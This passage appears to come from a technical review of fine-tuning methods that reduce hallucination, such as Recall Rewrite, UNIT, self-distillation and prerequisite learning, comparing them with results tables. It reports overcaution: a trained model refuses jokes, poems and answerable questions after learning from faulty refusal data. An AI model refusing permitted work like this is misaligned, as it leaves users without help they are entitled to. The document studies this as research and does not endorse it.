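| 2 | 1931 | 1934 | yes | yes |
| 3 | in the 1930s | 1931 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1934 | in the 1930s | no | yes |
| 5 | 1928 | 1934 | no | yes |

Three questions got an agreeing answer, which is enough. But three also got a contradicting answer, one more than allowed, so the claim counts as unknown and the rewriter deletes it. If the model had answered question 4 with "in the 1930s" both times, the claim would have stayed.

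The rule requires two agreeing questions because a badly written question can give away the answer, and it allows two contradicting ones because a vague question can have several correct answers. Both problems occur in practice. One demonstration said that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but three named the wrong city, so the rewriter deleted a date that the model could evidently recall. For 19% of the deleted claims, no answer contradicted the claim, but too few agreed with it.

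Becker and colleagues' other method, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the base model's own answer instead of the human one. The base model expands its answer, a second model checks every claim against Wikipedia, and a rewriter writes a new answer from the supported claims. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a similar method that also covers answers whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as calculations. The method cuts these answers at the first error and ends them with "Unsure from here".

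### A comparison on one model

Becker and colleagues used each method to prepare 3,468 demonstrations from Open Assistant (OASST1) and trained a copy of Qwen 3 4B on each version. They asked each trained model for 500 biographies and for descriptions of the 500 subjects in WildHalu, a test that covers fields such as computing, finance and geography. About half of the WildHalu subjects have no Wikipedia page, so they checked those descriptions with web searches.

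| Training data | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers (standard SFT) | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

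UNIT made almost as many supported claims as standard SFT and about 2,900 fewer unsupported ones. Recall Rewrite reduced the unsupported claims much further, from about 9,000 to 2,000, but also lost half of the supported ones.

More data alone did not help much. Standard SFT on Tülu 3, a much larger public collection of demonstrations, produced biographies in which 34.4% of the claims were supported.

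The refusals explain much of Recall Rewrite's lead. The model mostly refused to write about people it would have got wrong. For 224 of the 252 people it refused to write about, fewer than 40% of the claims in the standard model's biography were true. Skipping these people raises the share of supported claims even if the other biographies are no better. On the 248 people that both models wrote about, about 49% of claims were supported after standard SFT and 56% after Recall Rewrite. So about 8 points of the 20-point difference in the table come from more accurate biographies, and 12 come from refusals.

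FActScore exaggerates the difference further, because Becker and colleagues count each refusal as a fully supported answer. Recall Rewrite's FActScore on biographies is 76.4%, compared with 34.1% for standard SFT. The biographies it did write must have averaged about 52%, since

(252 × 100% + 248 × 52%) ÷ 500 ≈ 76%

By this measure, a model that refused every prompt would score 100%.

How often the model refuses depends heavily on how many refusals the training data contains. Recall Rewrite had turned 302 of the demonstrations into refusals. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of these and left the other edited answers as they were, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252. The share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's 45.1%, and the model made far fewer supported claims than UNIT (2,989). On biographies, Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNIT therefore seems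 to come from its refusals and not from a better choice of claims to delete. On WildHalu, the model trained with 100 refusals kept a small lead over UNIT, at 82.8%.

The same experiment included other versions of the rule. Allowing no contradictions reduced the share of claims classed as known from 79.4% to 62.3%. It raised the share of supported claims in biographies to 49.3% but lowered their number to 2,802. A developer can therefore choose how cautious the model should be before training it, but changing that choice requires training it again.

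### Changing only the share of known claims

The methods in the comparison differ in several ways, including length, wording and the number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test with three versions. All three used the same 1,777 prompts with answers and the same 302 refusals, but differed in which factual claims stayed in the answers. The model could recall all of these claims in one version, half in another and none in the third.

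| Claims the model could recall | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet the first refused 214 biographies and the third only 4. Imitation can explain this difference. If the training answers contain only facts that the model can recall, a lack of knowledge is a good sign that a refusal should follow, but it stops being a sign if the answers also state facts that the model lacks. This result is better evidence that unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess than the experiments with invented places, because the models in those experiments had no examples of abstaining.

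The share of supported claims barely differs between the 50% and 0% versions, so the damage does not grow steadily with the share of unknown claims. This is possibly because the researchers set the ratio within each answer, so nearly every answer in both versions probably stated something the model could not recall. That may be enough to teach it to guess. About a fifth of the factual claims in the original demonstrations were unknown. The test did not cover shares that low, so it does not show how much harm they do.

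Even the 0% version did slightly better than standard SFT on both tests. All of its factual claims were unfamiliar, so the improvement may come from its shorter answers and the added refusals. Brevity cannot explain why the 100% version was the most accurate, because its answers were the longest, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 12.6 in the 0% version. The experiment covers only one base model and one dataset.

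### Comparison with later training stages

Assistants usually go through preference training and RL after SFT, and these later stages might repair the damage. To find out, Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage. They compared these copies with two models they trained from the same base model.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims | Biographies refused |
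|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 77.9% | 30.7% | 4,638 | 9 |
| Official, after preference training | 76.6% | 45.7% | 5,230 | 200 |
| Official, after RL | 78.5% | 51.8% | 4,860 | 229 |
| Standard SFT on Open Assistant | 77.9% | 37.3% | 5,347 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite on Open Assistant | 82.7% | 47.3% | 3,730 | 120 |

The official model also became more accurate on biographies as it refused more of them. Unlike Recall Rewrite, preference training also increased the number of supported claims, because the model wrote much more when it did not refuse. On WildHalu, the later stages made little difference, and Recall Rewrite did better than any official version.

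The official versions were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the methods. Becker and colleagues did not apply preference training or RL to a Recall Rewrite model, so it is unknown whether the gains add up.

### Why FLAME did not help

FLAME trains on the model's own answers to fact-seeking prompts. In Lin and colleagues' original experiments, it raised the biography score after SFT by 4.8 points, but in Becker and colleagues' comparison, it lowered the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 34.0%.

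Model size may be one reason. Lin and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters, while Qwen 3 4B has 4 billion, so the demonstrations it writes itself presumably contain more invented claims. The results of Evidence Rewrite fit this explanation. Checking the model's own answers and removing unsupported claims raised the share from 34.0% to 37.8%, and expanding the answers before the check raised it to 42.3%.

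Length may be another reason. After SFT, the original FLAME model wrote shorter biographies than the standard model. In the newer comparison, FLAME's biographies were no shorter than the standard model's, and FLAME showed no gain.

The original gain may also have been unusually large. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* attempted to rebuild FLAME, and the SFT stage added only 0.7 points. On the knowledge-heavy FAVA prompts, the rebuilt full method scored 50.9%, compared with 51.5% for the standard pipeline. Becker and colleagues left out FLAME's preference stage, so their result does not apply to the full method.

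### False refusals

Some of Recall Rewrite's refusals are mistakes. On WildHalu, it refused 55 prompts, including 8 that the standard model had answered mostly correctly. One of those 8 was about the anti-clotting drug Lovenox, and all 21 claims in the standard model's answer were supported.

UnknownBench measures this problem on a larger scale by mixing ordinary questions with an equal number that have no answer. In one part, the unanswerable questions are real questions with some nouns replaced by invented ones. Recall Rewrite refused 79% of these, compared with 51% for standard SFT. But the published precision figures imply that it also refused about 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24% for standard SFT. The share of questions it handled correctly rose by less than 3 points, to 65.9%.

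Becker and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 on all three parts of the test, at 69–70%. However, a model that refused every question would score 67%, so a high F1 here is weak evidence that the model refuses the right questions.

Errors in the training data probably cause some of the false refusals. Of the 302 demonstrations that became refusals, 114 had lost at most a quarter of their factual claims, and 7 had lost none. One of the 7 was a logic puzzle: if all pizzas are food and I have eaten no food today, have I eaten any pizza? The rewriter replaced the answer with a refusal on the grounds that too little information remained, although there were no claims to remove. More than half of the 114 were answers with code, where deleting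 one claim about how the code works doesn't necessarily affect the code.

The model then generalised from these refusals to tasks that need no facts. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. It did as well as the standard model on the other prompts, so its lower score was entirely due to these refusals. Becker and colleagues suggest not letting the rewriter refuse when it has removed no claims. This would fix only 7 of the 302 cases, so the rewriter would also need a stricter definition of too little information.

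### Cost and the stronger model

Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 for the 3,468 demonstrations. At that rate, a million demonstrations would cost about $12,700, plus the computing time for the base model to give ten answers per claim. About two thirds of the cost was for splitting the answers and writing the questions. A developer could reuse this work for the next base model, since it does not depend on the model. Becker and colleagues still consider the method too expensive for large collections, and see it more as a precise way to study the problem.

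The method also needs a stronger model to choose the claims, write the questions, judge the answers and edit the text, and that model's mistakes end up in the training data. When it had to remove a claim about a certain kind of expression from a demonstration about the programming language Rust, it rewrote the program to avoid that kind of expression. Such large changes seem to be uncommon. The typical edited answer kept 97% of its characters, and more than a third of the answers that did not become refusals lost no claims.

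A stronger model could also improve the demonstrations in ways unrelated to familiarity, such as by wording them more clearly. This cannot explain the results of the test with different shares of known claims, because GPT-5 mini edited all three versions. But Evidence Rewrite used GPT-4o mini, an older model, so some of the difference between it and Recall Rewrite may come from the editing model.

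## Learning a task without damaging stored facts

Editing demonstrations claim by claim requires a stronger model and deletes true facts that the developer may want the model to learn. Other remedies keep those facts in the demonstrations and instead limit which parameters can change, penalise changes in the model's predictions, or alter what else the model trains on and when. Most of these remedies come from research on continual learning, which studies how to train a network on new material without losing the old, so their tests mostly measure how many correct answers the model loses rather than how many false ones it invents.

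### Freezing part of the model

If a model only needs to learn how to answer, a developer can freeze the parameters that would otherwise store new facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried this on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using their mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown questions.

| Parameters updated | Unknown training facts learned | Known training questions correct | Held-out known questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
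| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no Unknown questions in the training data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers could change, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept most of the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that it kept them because it learned so few new facts, not because of anything special about attention. Results from updating different parts of the feed-forward layers support this. The model got 91.8% of the held-out questions right when it learned 9% of the new facts, and 88.3% when it learned 24%. Freezing parts of the model therefore works much like early stopping, but doesn't require choosing when to stop.

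The developer still has to pick the right parameters. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, training all the attention parameters caused forgetting again, possibly because larger models have enough of these parameters to store the new facts. To prevent the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues had to limit training to one of the four kinds of attention weight matrix.

Freezing may do nothing to stop the model from guessing. The unfamiliar demonstrations still reward it for stating a fact, and if it can't memorise their answers, it can learn the blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe. The held-out questions don't test this because they are all about known facts.

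### Staying close to an earlier copy

Freezing is unsuitable when the model should learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation:

1. Train the model on the HighlyKnown questions for one epoch, so that it learns the format.
2. Save a frozen copy.
3. Continue training on the full mixture, with a penalty for predictions that differ from the copy's.

The loss is

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

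L_task is the usual SFT loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each token position, the penalty is

τ² × Σ P_copy(*t*) × log [ P_copy(*t*) ÷ P_model(*t*) ]

where the sum runs over every token *t* in the vocabulary and τ is a temperature applied to both sets of probabilities. L_distill is the average over the positions in a training batch. It is zero if the model and the copy agree exactly, and it grows fastest when the model lowers the probability of a token that the copy considers likely.

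A simple case shows how a model can learn a new answer under this penalty. Suppose the copy places the invented town of Bergadena in Italy with probability 0.50, Spain with 0.30, Greece with 0.02 and other countries with 0.18, while the demonstration's answer is Greece. Ordinary SFT pushes Greece towards 1 and everything else towards 0. With λ = 1 and τ = 1, the loss is instead lowest when Greece has a probability of (1 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.51 and each other country has half its former probability. Greece now ranks first, so the model has learned the fact, but Italy is still ahead of Spain. (Kaplan and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.5, which gives different numbers.)

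With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out questions fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak, compared with 15 after ordinary SFT. The self-distilled model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. In the two larger models, held-out accuracy stayed at about 95%, compared with 85–86% after ordinary SFT. On MaybeKnown questions, the small model scored about 58% with self-distillation instead of 43%, but there was no benefit on WeaklyKnown questions.

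When Kaplan and colleagues used the base model itself as the copy, the trained model learned new facts more slowly and did worse on held-out questions, probably because the penalty also made it harder for the model to learn the format. Copies saved after more than one epoch protected old facts less well.

Self-distillation does not teach the model to abstain, because the penalty keeps it close to the frozen copy, which has trained only on questions with answers. If a developer started from a copy that already abstains on unfamiliar questions, the penalty might preserve that behaviour, but Kaplan and colleagues did not try this.

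### Why limits on the weights did less

A penalty can also apply to the parameters themselves. Kaplan and colleagues compared several such methods in the same experiment, each at its best setting:

| Method | Held-out known questions correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (shrinks parameters towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from an earlier copy's parameters | 80.9% | 94.9% |
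| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Elastic weight consolidation puts the heaviest penalty on changes to the parameters that matter most for old knowledge. Identifying them normally requires the old training data. Kaplan and colleagues had no access to the pre-training data, so they used a sample of HighlyKnown questions instead, which may have put the method at a disadvantage. A much stronger penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

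In the associative-memory account of interference, the harm that a training step on Bergadena does to stored facts about Milan depends on how similar the two cities are inside the model. The size of the parameter change does not depend on that similarity, so limiting that size restrains harmless and harmful changes equally. Self-distillation instead limits changes in answer scores, where the harm appears.

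An experiment with 10,000 invented places supports this. When Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the copy gave the highest probability at each position, forgetting was about 3 points, as with the full penalty. When they applied it to 76 random tokens, forgetting was about 10 points, no better than with ordinary SFT. The model's ranking of the plausible answers is apparently what needs protecting.

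The penalty covers only the training examples, which don't include Milan. It presumably protects Milan through similar places in the familiar questions, which made up half of the training data in the main experiment. It might work less well on data with few familiar examples.

### A test on ordinary demonstrations

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 demonstrations from Alpaca, in which facts are scattered through longer answers. They measured answer quality with AlpacaEval, in which a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each model's answers with reference answers on 200 prompts. They measured forgetting with 229 factual questions whose answers the base model knew well.

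| Training | Answers preferred to the reference, after 4 epochs | Factual questions correct, after 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation and freezing both preserved more facts than ordinary SFT, but freezing somewhat reduced answer quality. Self-distillation's lead over ordinary SFT on AlpacaEval is too small to mean much, since the same base model scored from 37.8% to 39.8% in three evaluations. Its 5.7-point lead on the factual questions amounts to 13 questions.

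The comparison also depends on when training stops. After three epochs, the model trained with ordinary SFT got 86.9% of the factual questions right, more than either remedy achieved at any point. Its score fell to 80.3% after the fourth epoch, when its answers were rated best. Stopping one epoch earlier would have avoided the loss of facts, but the answers would have been rated lower. The remedies' advantage is that the developer doesn't have to choose between retaining facts and improving answers.

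The test does not show whether the models invented fewer facts in their long answers. All 229 questions were about facts the base model knew, and AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, not how many of its claims are true. Scoring the accuracy of biographies of obscure people would have been more informative.

### Ending with familiar examples

Dang and colleagues' KnownPatch method changes only the order of the training examples, saving a small batch of familiar ones for the end. When every earlier example was unfamiliar, a final batch of 20% undid most of the damage on questions about invented people. On real questions from EntityQuestions, the model did slightly better than one trained only on familiar examples. Even a batch of 5% worked much better than shuffling the same examples into the rest. The method also helped on reasoning tasks.

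Ending fine-tuning with a small batch of familiar demonstrations takes little work, because the developer has to find only a few of them instead of checking every demonstration. Zheng and colleagues used a similar brief retraining to recover facts that a model seemed to have lost. Dang and colleagues found that the final batch also increased the model's attention to the names in questions, so it may restore the model's access to facts that are still stored.

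These tests cover only facts the model knew before fine-tuning, so they don't measure two possible side effects of the final batch. It may make the model forget some of the new facts, as happened when Palit and colleagues undid part of a model's parameter changes to recover old facts. It may also make the model guess more often, because every question in the batch has a confident answer. Adding some unfamiliar questions answered with "I don't know" might prevent the extra guessing.

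### Mixing in unrelated text

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, found that text containing none of the old facts can help a model keep them. They first trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 facts it didn't know until it could recall them all. They then trained it on other material and tested how many of the original facts it still recalled. In some runs they added unrelated text, with two extra examples for every ordinary one. It was either random sequences of words or passages from a general collection called Knowledge Pile. When the later material was also new facts, the averages were:

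| Text added | Random codes recalled | PopQA facts recalled | TriviaQA facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| Random words, while learning the original facts | 28.8% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| General text, while learning the later facts | 27.8% | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| Both | 53.2% | 84.9% | 88.9% |

Using the same texts at the opposite stages made forgetting worse. Recall on TriviaQA fell to 8.8% with general text in the first stage and to 22.3% with random words in the second.

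Chen and colleagues explain the results through the directions in which training moves the parameters. Let **g**_old and **g**_new be the gradients of the loss on the old and new facts, which point in the direction that increases each loss fastest. After a small training step on the new facts with learning rate η,

change in the loss on old facts ≈ −η × (**g**_old · **g**_new)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the loss on the old facts rises. Adding general text can turn the combined step in a less harmful direction. This is only an intuition, because once a model has fully learned the old facts, **g**_old is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no change in that loss.

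A developer who starts from a finished base model can use only part of the method. The developer would have to add random words while the model learns the facts that need protection, but the model learned most facts during pre-training. General text can accompany any later training, and Chen and colleagues found that it also reduced forgetting of facts the models had known from the start. But it doesn't reliably help with every dataset. When the later material was chat, code and mathematics instead of facts, adding general text raised recall of the PopQA facts from 58.4% to 72.2% but slightly lowered recall of the TriviaQA facts. Mistral 7B forgot much less to begin with, and adding both random words and general text slightly reduced its recall of TriviaQA facts after it learned new facts.

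Chen and colleagues also tried penalising changes in the model's predictions, but this hardly helped. On three of the sets of later facts, average recall of the TriviaQA facts was 37.8% without any remedy, 38.9% with the penalty and 88.4% with both kinds of added text. Self-distillation may have worked better because Kaplan and colleagues kept familiar questions in the training data, so their penalty could act on some old facts. Chen and colleagues compared predictions with those of "the original reference model". If that was the model before it learned the first set of facts, the penalty would have favoured forgetting them.

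This experiment also measures only what a model retains. General text might preserve some of the different ways a base model responds to a question, including expressing doubt, but Chen and colleagues did not test for that.

### Teaching the facts first

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, make unfamiliar demonstrations familiar before SFT begins. Their method uses two LoRA modules, which a developer can attach to a model or remove:

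1. Split the demonstrations into single statements, reword each one many times, and train a knowledge module on the results.
2. Freeze the knowledge module and train a skill module on the demonstrations while both are attached.
3. Remove the knowledge module and use the base model with the skill module alone.

During the second step, the model already has the facts in the demonstrations, so it can learn to recall them instead of guessing. The model loses those facts in the third step, so the method suits developers who want to teach a task, not new facts.

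For long answers, Liu and colleagues also train on invented people, with five versions of the knowledge about each person. One knowledge module might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only her birthplace. The example biography changes to match, so the skill module has to learn to write only what the attached knowledge module contains. This is the only method in this group that directly trains a model to limit its answers to what it has stored.

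They tested it on Llama 3 8B, with these results for biographies of real people:

| Training | Claims supported | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT on Wikipedia text | 32.7% | 20.8 |
| SFT on well-known people only | 41.2% | 15.4 |
| SFT on the invented people, without the knowledge modules | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Prerequisite learning on the invented people | 45.3% | 16.0 |

The same kind of invented data did great harm without the knowledge modules but gave the best result with them, which is strong evidence that learning the facts first makes the difference. A model trained this way made about as many supported claims per biography as one trained with ordinary SFT (roughly 7), but about 9 unsupported claims instead of 14. Shorter answers do not explain the whole gain, because the method also did better when Liu and colleagues compared models that wrote biographies of similar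 length. On short questions, where they used a simpler version of the method, accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 47.9%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the skill module relies on stored knowledge by training two knowledge modules with conflicting facts about the same invented people. With either one attached, about 95% of the model's answers matched that module's facts. With neither attached, the model still matched one set of facts 15.5% of the time, and it must have been guessing because it could not have known them. The short-answer version had learned to use stored facts but not to abstain when there were none.

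Liu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to abstain. For each invented fact, they made a version of the knowledge without it and changed the matching answer to "I don't know". They compared this model with one trained to abstain on real questions it couldn't answer, as in R-Tuning. The new model abstained on 85.6% of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 85.3% for the R-Tuning model, but it still refused 33.6% of the questions it could answer, compared with 35.5%. These gains are very small. The practical advantage is that the developer chooses which invented facts the model lacks and doesn't have to sample the model's answers to find out.

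The same approach can teach degrees of confidence. Liu and colleagues gave the model 15, 6 or 1 rewordings of an invented fact and trained it to respond with "I'm sure", "I think it might be" or "I don't know, my guess is", respectively. Although all of its training examples were invented, the model generally expressed more confidence on questions about real subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more views.

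## True demonstrations or demonstrations the model can support

The best answer for a reader can be a poor one to train on. In one Open Assistant prompt, a user quotes a lyric and asks which song it comes from. The human answer, "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, is correct, but Qwen3-4B-Base answered "Beautiful Day" by U2 in all ten of its attempts. When Becker and colleagues fitted the demonstration to this model, the correct answer became a refusal. This gives up a true answer to a simple question, but training on that answer may teach the model to guess.

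### Three standards for a demonstration

A developer can ask whether a claim in a demonstration is true, whether the model recalls it, or whether the model believes it. A claim is true if it matches the facts, regardless of what the model has stored. The model recalls a claim if it usually gives that claim when asked relevant questions. Belief is harder to define for a language model. In practice, researchers present the model with a claim and test whether it rates the claim as true, using either its answers or a probe of its internal activity.

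A model can believe a claim that it doesn't recall. In the earlier example of the Volvo B58, a probe ranked Volvo above BMW as the manufacturer, although the model usually answered BMW. Training on a claim like this is probably safer than training on one that the model neither recalls nor believes, but filtering by recall alone would remove both.

The table below shows four possible answers to the prompt "what is dark matter" for a model that always gives dark matter's share of all matter as 27%. It does not take belief into account.

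| | The model recalls it | The model does not recall it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "It does not interact with the electromagnetic field." Training teaches the model to state facts it has stored. | "It makes up about 85% of all matter." Training may eventually store the figure, but also rewards giving figures without knowing them. |
| False | "It makes up about 27% of all matter." Training teaches the model to report what it has stored, and reinforces the mistake. | "It makes up about 60% of all matter." Training rewards guessing and may store a new falsehood. |

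The dispute is over the answers of 85%, which is true but unfamiliar, and 27%, which is familiar but false. Nobody would defend the answer of 60% or object to the one about the electromagnetic field. A demonstrator who knew about the model's mistake might avoid both the unfamiliar answer and the false one by writing that dark matter makes up about 27% of the universe's mass and energy. This statement is true and close to what the model has stored, though Becker and colleagues did not test whether the model recalls it in this form.

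### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties that an AI system has if the following hold for every statement S:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

A system that is honest and has correct beliefs is therefore truthful. Fitting demonstrations to a model is meant to make it honest, but this leads to true answers only if the model's beliefs are correct, which depends mostly on pre-training. If the correct figure is 85%, a model that believes it is 27% is honest but not truthful when it answers 27%, and it could answer correctly only by stating something it doesn't believe.

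Evans and colleagues argue that society should hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the world more easily than against a system's beliefs. They also warn of "strategic delusion", where training rewards both honesty and a certain false statement, and a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Since no system can avoid every error, they propose banning negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that current AI could feasibly have recognised as such.

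These arguments concern a trained model's output and don't settle which demonstrations to train it on, because training on true demonstrations could still lead the model to produce more false statements.

### The case for putting truth first

A model trained only on what it already recalls will keep its misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes it likely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that you smash a mirror. The largest models of that time were generally the least truthful on the paper's questions, probably because they had learned common human errors better. A well-learned misconception easily passes a recall test because the model gives it every time.

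There is little evidence on how much this matters. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite model scored 55.5%, compared with 54.4% after standard SFT. Evidence Rewrite, which checks the model's own claims against Wikipedia, scored 52.2%. So fitting demonstrations to the model did no visible harm on this test, and checking the facts didn't visibly help. But the training set was small and may have covered few of the misconceptions in the test.

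Fitted answers can also be less useful. In one demonstration, the question is how much wood a woodchuck would chuck, and the answer is one pound, based on how much the animal eats in a day. The base model's outputs contradicted this figure every time, so it was changed to "a modest amount of wood". Such small losses accumulate, and the Recall Rewrite model's biographies contained only about half as many supported claims as the standard model's.

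Another drawback is that a fitted dataset suits only one model. Becker and colleagues had to edit Open Assistant separately for Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. Of the 39,853 claims that needed stored knowledge, Qwen failed the recall test on 8,199 and OLMo on 7,685. The totals are similar, but the two models may have failed on different claims. If a developer reused the Qwen dataset for a larger model that could recall "Dear Prudence", the refusal would train that model to withhold an answer it could give.

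Unedited demonstrations don't suit every model equally well either. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* trained two models on increasing amounts of LFRQA, a collection of long human-written answers on subjects such as finance and biomedicine:

| Share of LFRQA used | Llama 3.1 8B, supported claims in biographies | Qwen 2.5 14B, supported claims in biographies |
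|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.5% | 41.1% |
| 40% | 53.4% | 51.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
| 100% | 50.2% | 49.6% |

More of the same data made Llama less accurate and Qwen more accurate. The paper suggests that more of the data is unfamiliar to weaker models. Removing uncertain claims from the full set also helped Llama (20.4 points) more than Qwen (4.9 points). However, the models differ in more than their knowledge, and Qwen's accuracy rose only between the two smallest amounts of data. The effect of training on a true demonstration can differ from one model to another.

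### The case for putting fit first

A demonstration that answers one question can teach habits that affect every answer the model gives. LIMA, a collection of carefully chosen demonstrations, includes an answer that cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the claim that certain brain cells migrate. The UNIT paper uses this as an example of a detail that a model is unlikely to have learned in pre-training. The citation helps someone reading that answer, but a model trained on it may never give that citation again and may still learn to support other claims with references it has to invent.

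Human demonstrators can't solve this by admitting ignorance more often because, as Evans and colleagues also note, people say "I don't know" in different situations than the model should.

The experiments also show that more accurate demonstrations don't always produce a more accurate model. In FLAME's pilot study, Lin and colleagues found that a model trained on biographies written with retrieved passages was slightly less accurate than one trained on the base model's own biographies, even though the base model's biographies were less accurate. When Becker and colleagues varied only the share of claims that the model could recall, training only on claims it could recall worked best.

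Developers can give a model unfamiliar facts without putting them in the demonstrations. Becker and colleagues consider further pre-training and retrieval better ways to add knowledge. Developers could then use SFT mainly to teach the model how to answer.

For true claims that the model does not know, such as the figure of 85%, fit with the model's knowledge therefore seems the better guide. But fit is not a good reason to keep a claim that the model recalls and the developer knows to be false. The reader would lose nothing if the 27% were deleted, and the model would still not have to state an unfamiliar figure.

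### Keeping only claims that pass both tests

One compromise is to keep only the claims that are true and that the model recalls. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* comes close to testing this, but it filters claims with a probe of the model's internal activity, which measures belief rather than recall. The table shows the share of the fine-tuned models' claims that were supported when they defined medical terms that were not in their training data.

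| Claims in the demonstrations | Mistral 7B Instruct | Gemma 7B IT | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Wikipedia | 56.8% | 44.1% | 48.9% |
| From Wikipedia and accepted by the probe | 64.1% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| From the model's own answers and supported by Wikipedia | 60.9% | 54.6% | 57.9% |
| From the model's own answers and accepted by the probe | 68.8% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

Removing the Wikipedia claims that the probe rejected made all three models 6 to 11 points more accurate. This supports the compromise, because the claims were true before and after filtering. The best results came from claims that the model had written and the probe had accepted. Nobody had checked whether these were true, so the demonstrations evidently did not have to be free of errors to improve accuracy.

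Truth may still matter despite these results, because the probe learned from claims labelled with the help of Wikipedia and so partly detects truth. In a sample of biographies, the claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be less detailed than those that only Wikipedia supported, and vaguer claims are easier to get right. Mistral also refused more often on medical terms after training on its own probe-accepted claims (18.3% of the time) than after training on its own Wikipedia-supported ones (3.3%), though the test used only 100 terms and refusal rates varied widely between runs. The paper did not apply both filters to the model's own answers, so it does not show whether removing the remaining falsehoods helps.

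A strict filter can leave nothing to train on. When the researchers applied Llama 2's probe to the Wikipedia biographies, the probe rejected every claim. If a filter removes most of a dataset, the developer should suspect the filter before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

### Stating the doubt

A developer can keep a true but unfamiliar claim in a demonstration and add that the model is unsure of it, instead of deleting the claim. One version of UNIT does this by adding a list of uncertain claims. In the paper's example, the ordinary answer to a prompt about Paris says that the city is the capital of France, has the Eiffel Tower and the Palace of Versailles, and has more than 3 million inhabitants. The version with deletions keeps only the statement that Paris is the capital. The version with a list keeps the whole answer and adds that the model is not sure about the palace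 or the population.

The list would help a reader here, since the palace is in the town of Versailles and the city has only about 2 million inhabitants. More generally, Evans and colleagues note that a statement that is probably true can still be unacceptable if its wording suggests too much confidence. Expressing suitable doubt would remove that objection.

But as with R-Tuning, SFT still trains the model to write the unfamiliar claims, and the models trained on these lists of doubts could barely distinguish their false claims from their true ones. The lists also have to fit a particular model as closely as deletions do, because "I am not sure about the population" may be accurate for Llama but wrong for Qwen.

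*LoGU* (2025) distinguishes two problems with expressing doubt in long answers. In uncertainty suppression, a model tends not to express doubt. In uncertainty misalignment, it expresses doubt inaccurately, as the UNIT models did. The paper's method revises the training answers claim by claim and follows SFT with DPO. It reports higher accuracy, fewer hallucinations, and answers that remain comprehensive. DPO may matter because SFT only gives the model examples of doubt to imitate, while preference pairs can also include misplaced doubt as the rejected answer.

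### Putting the missing fact in the prompt

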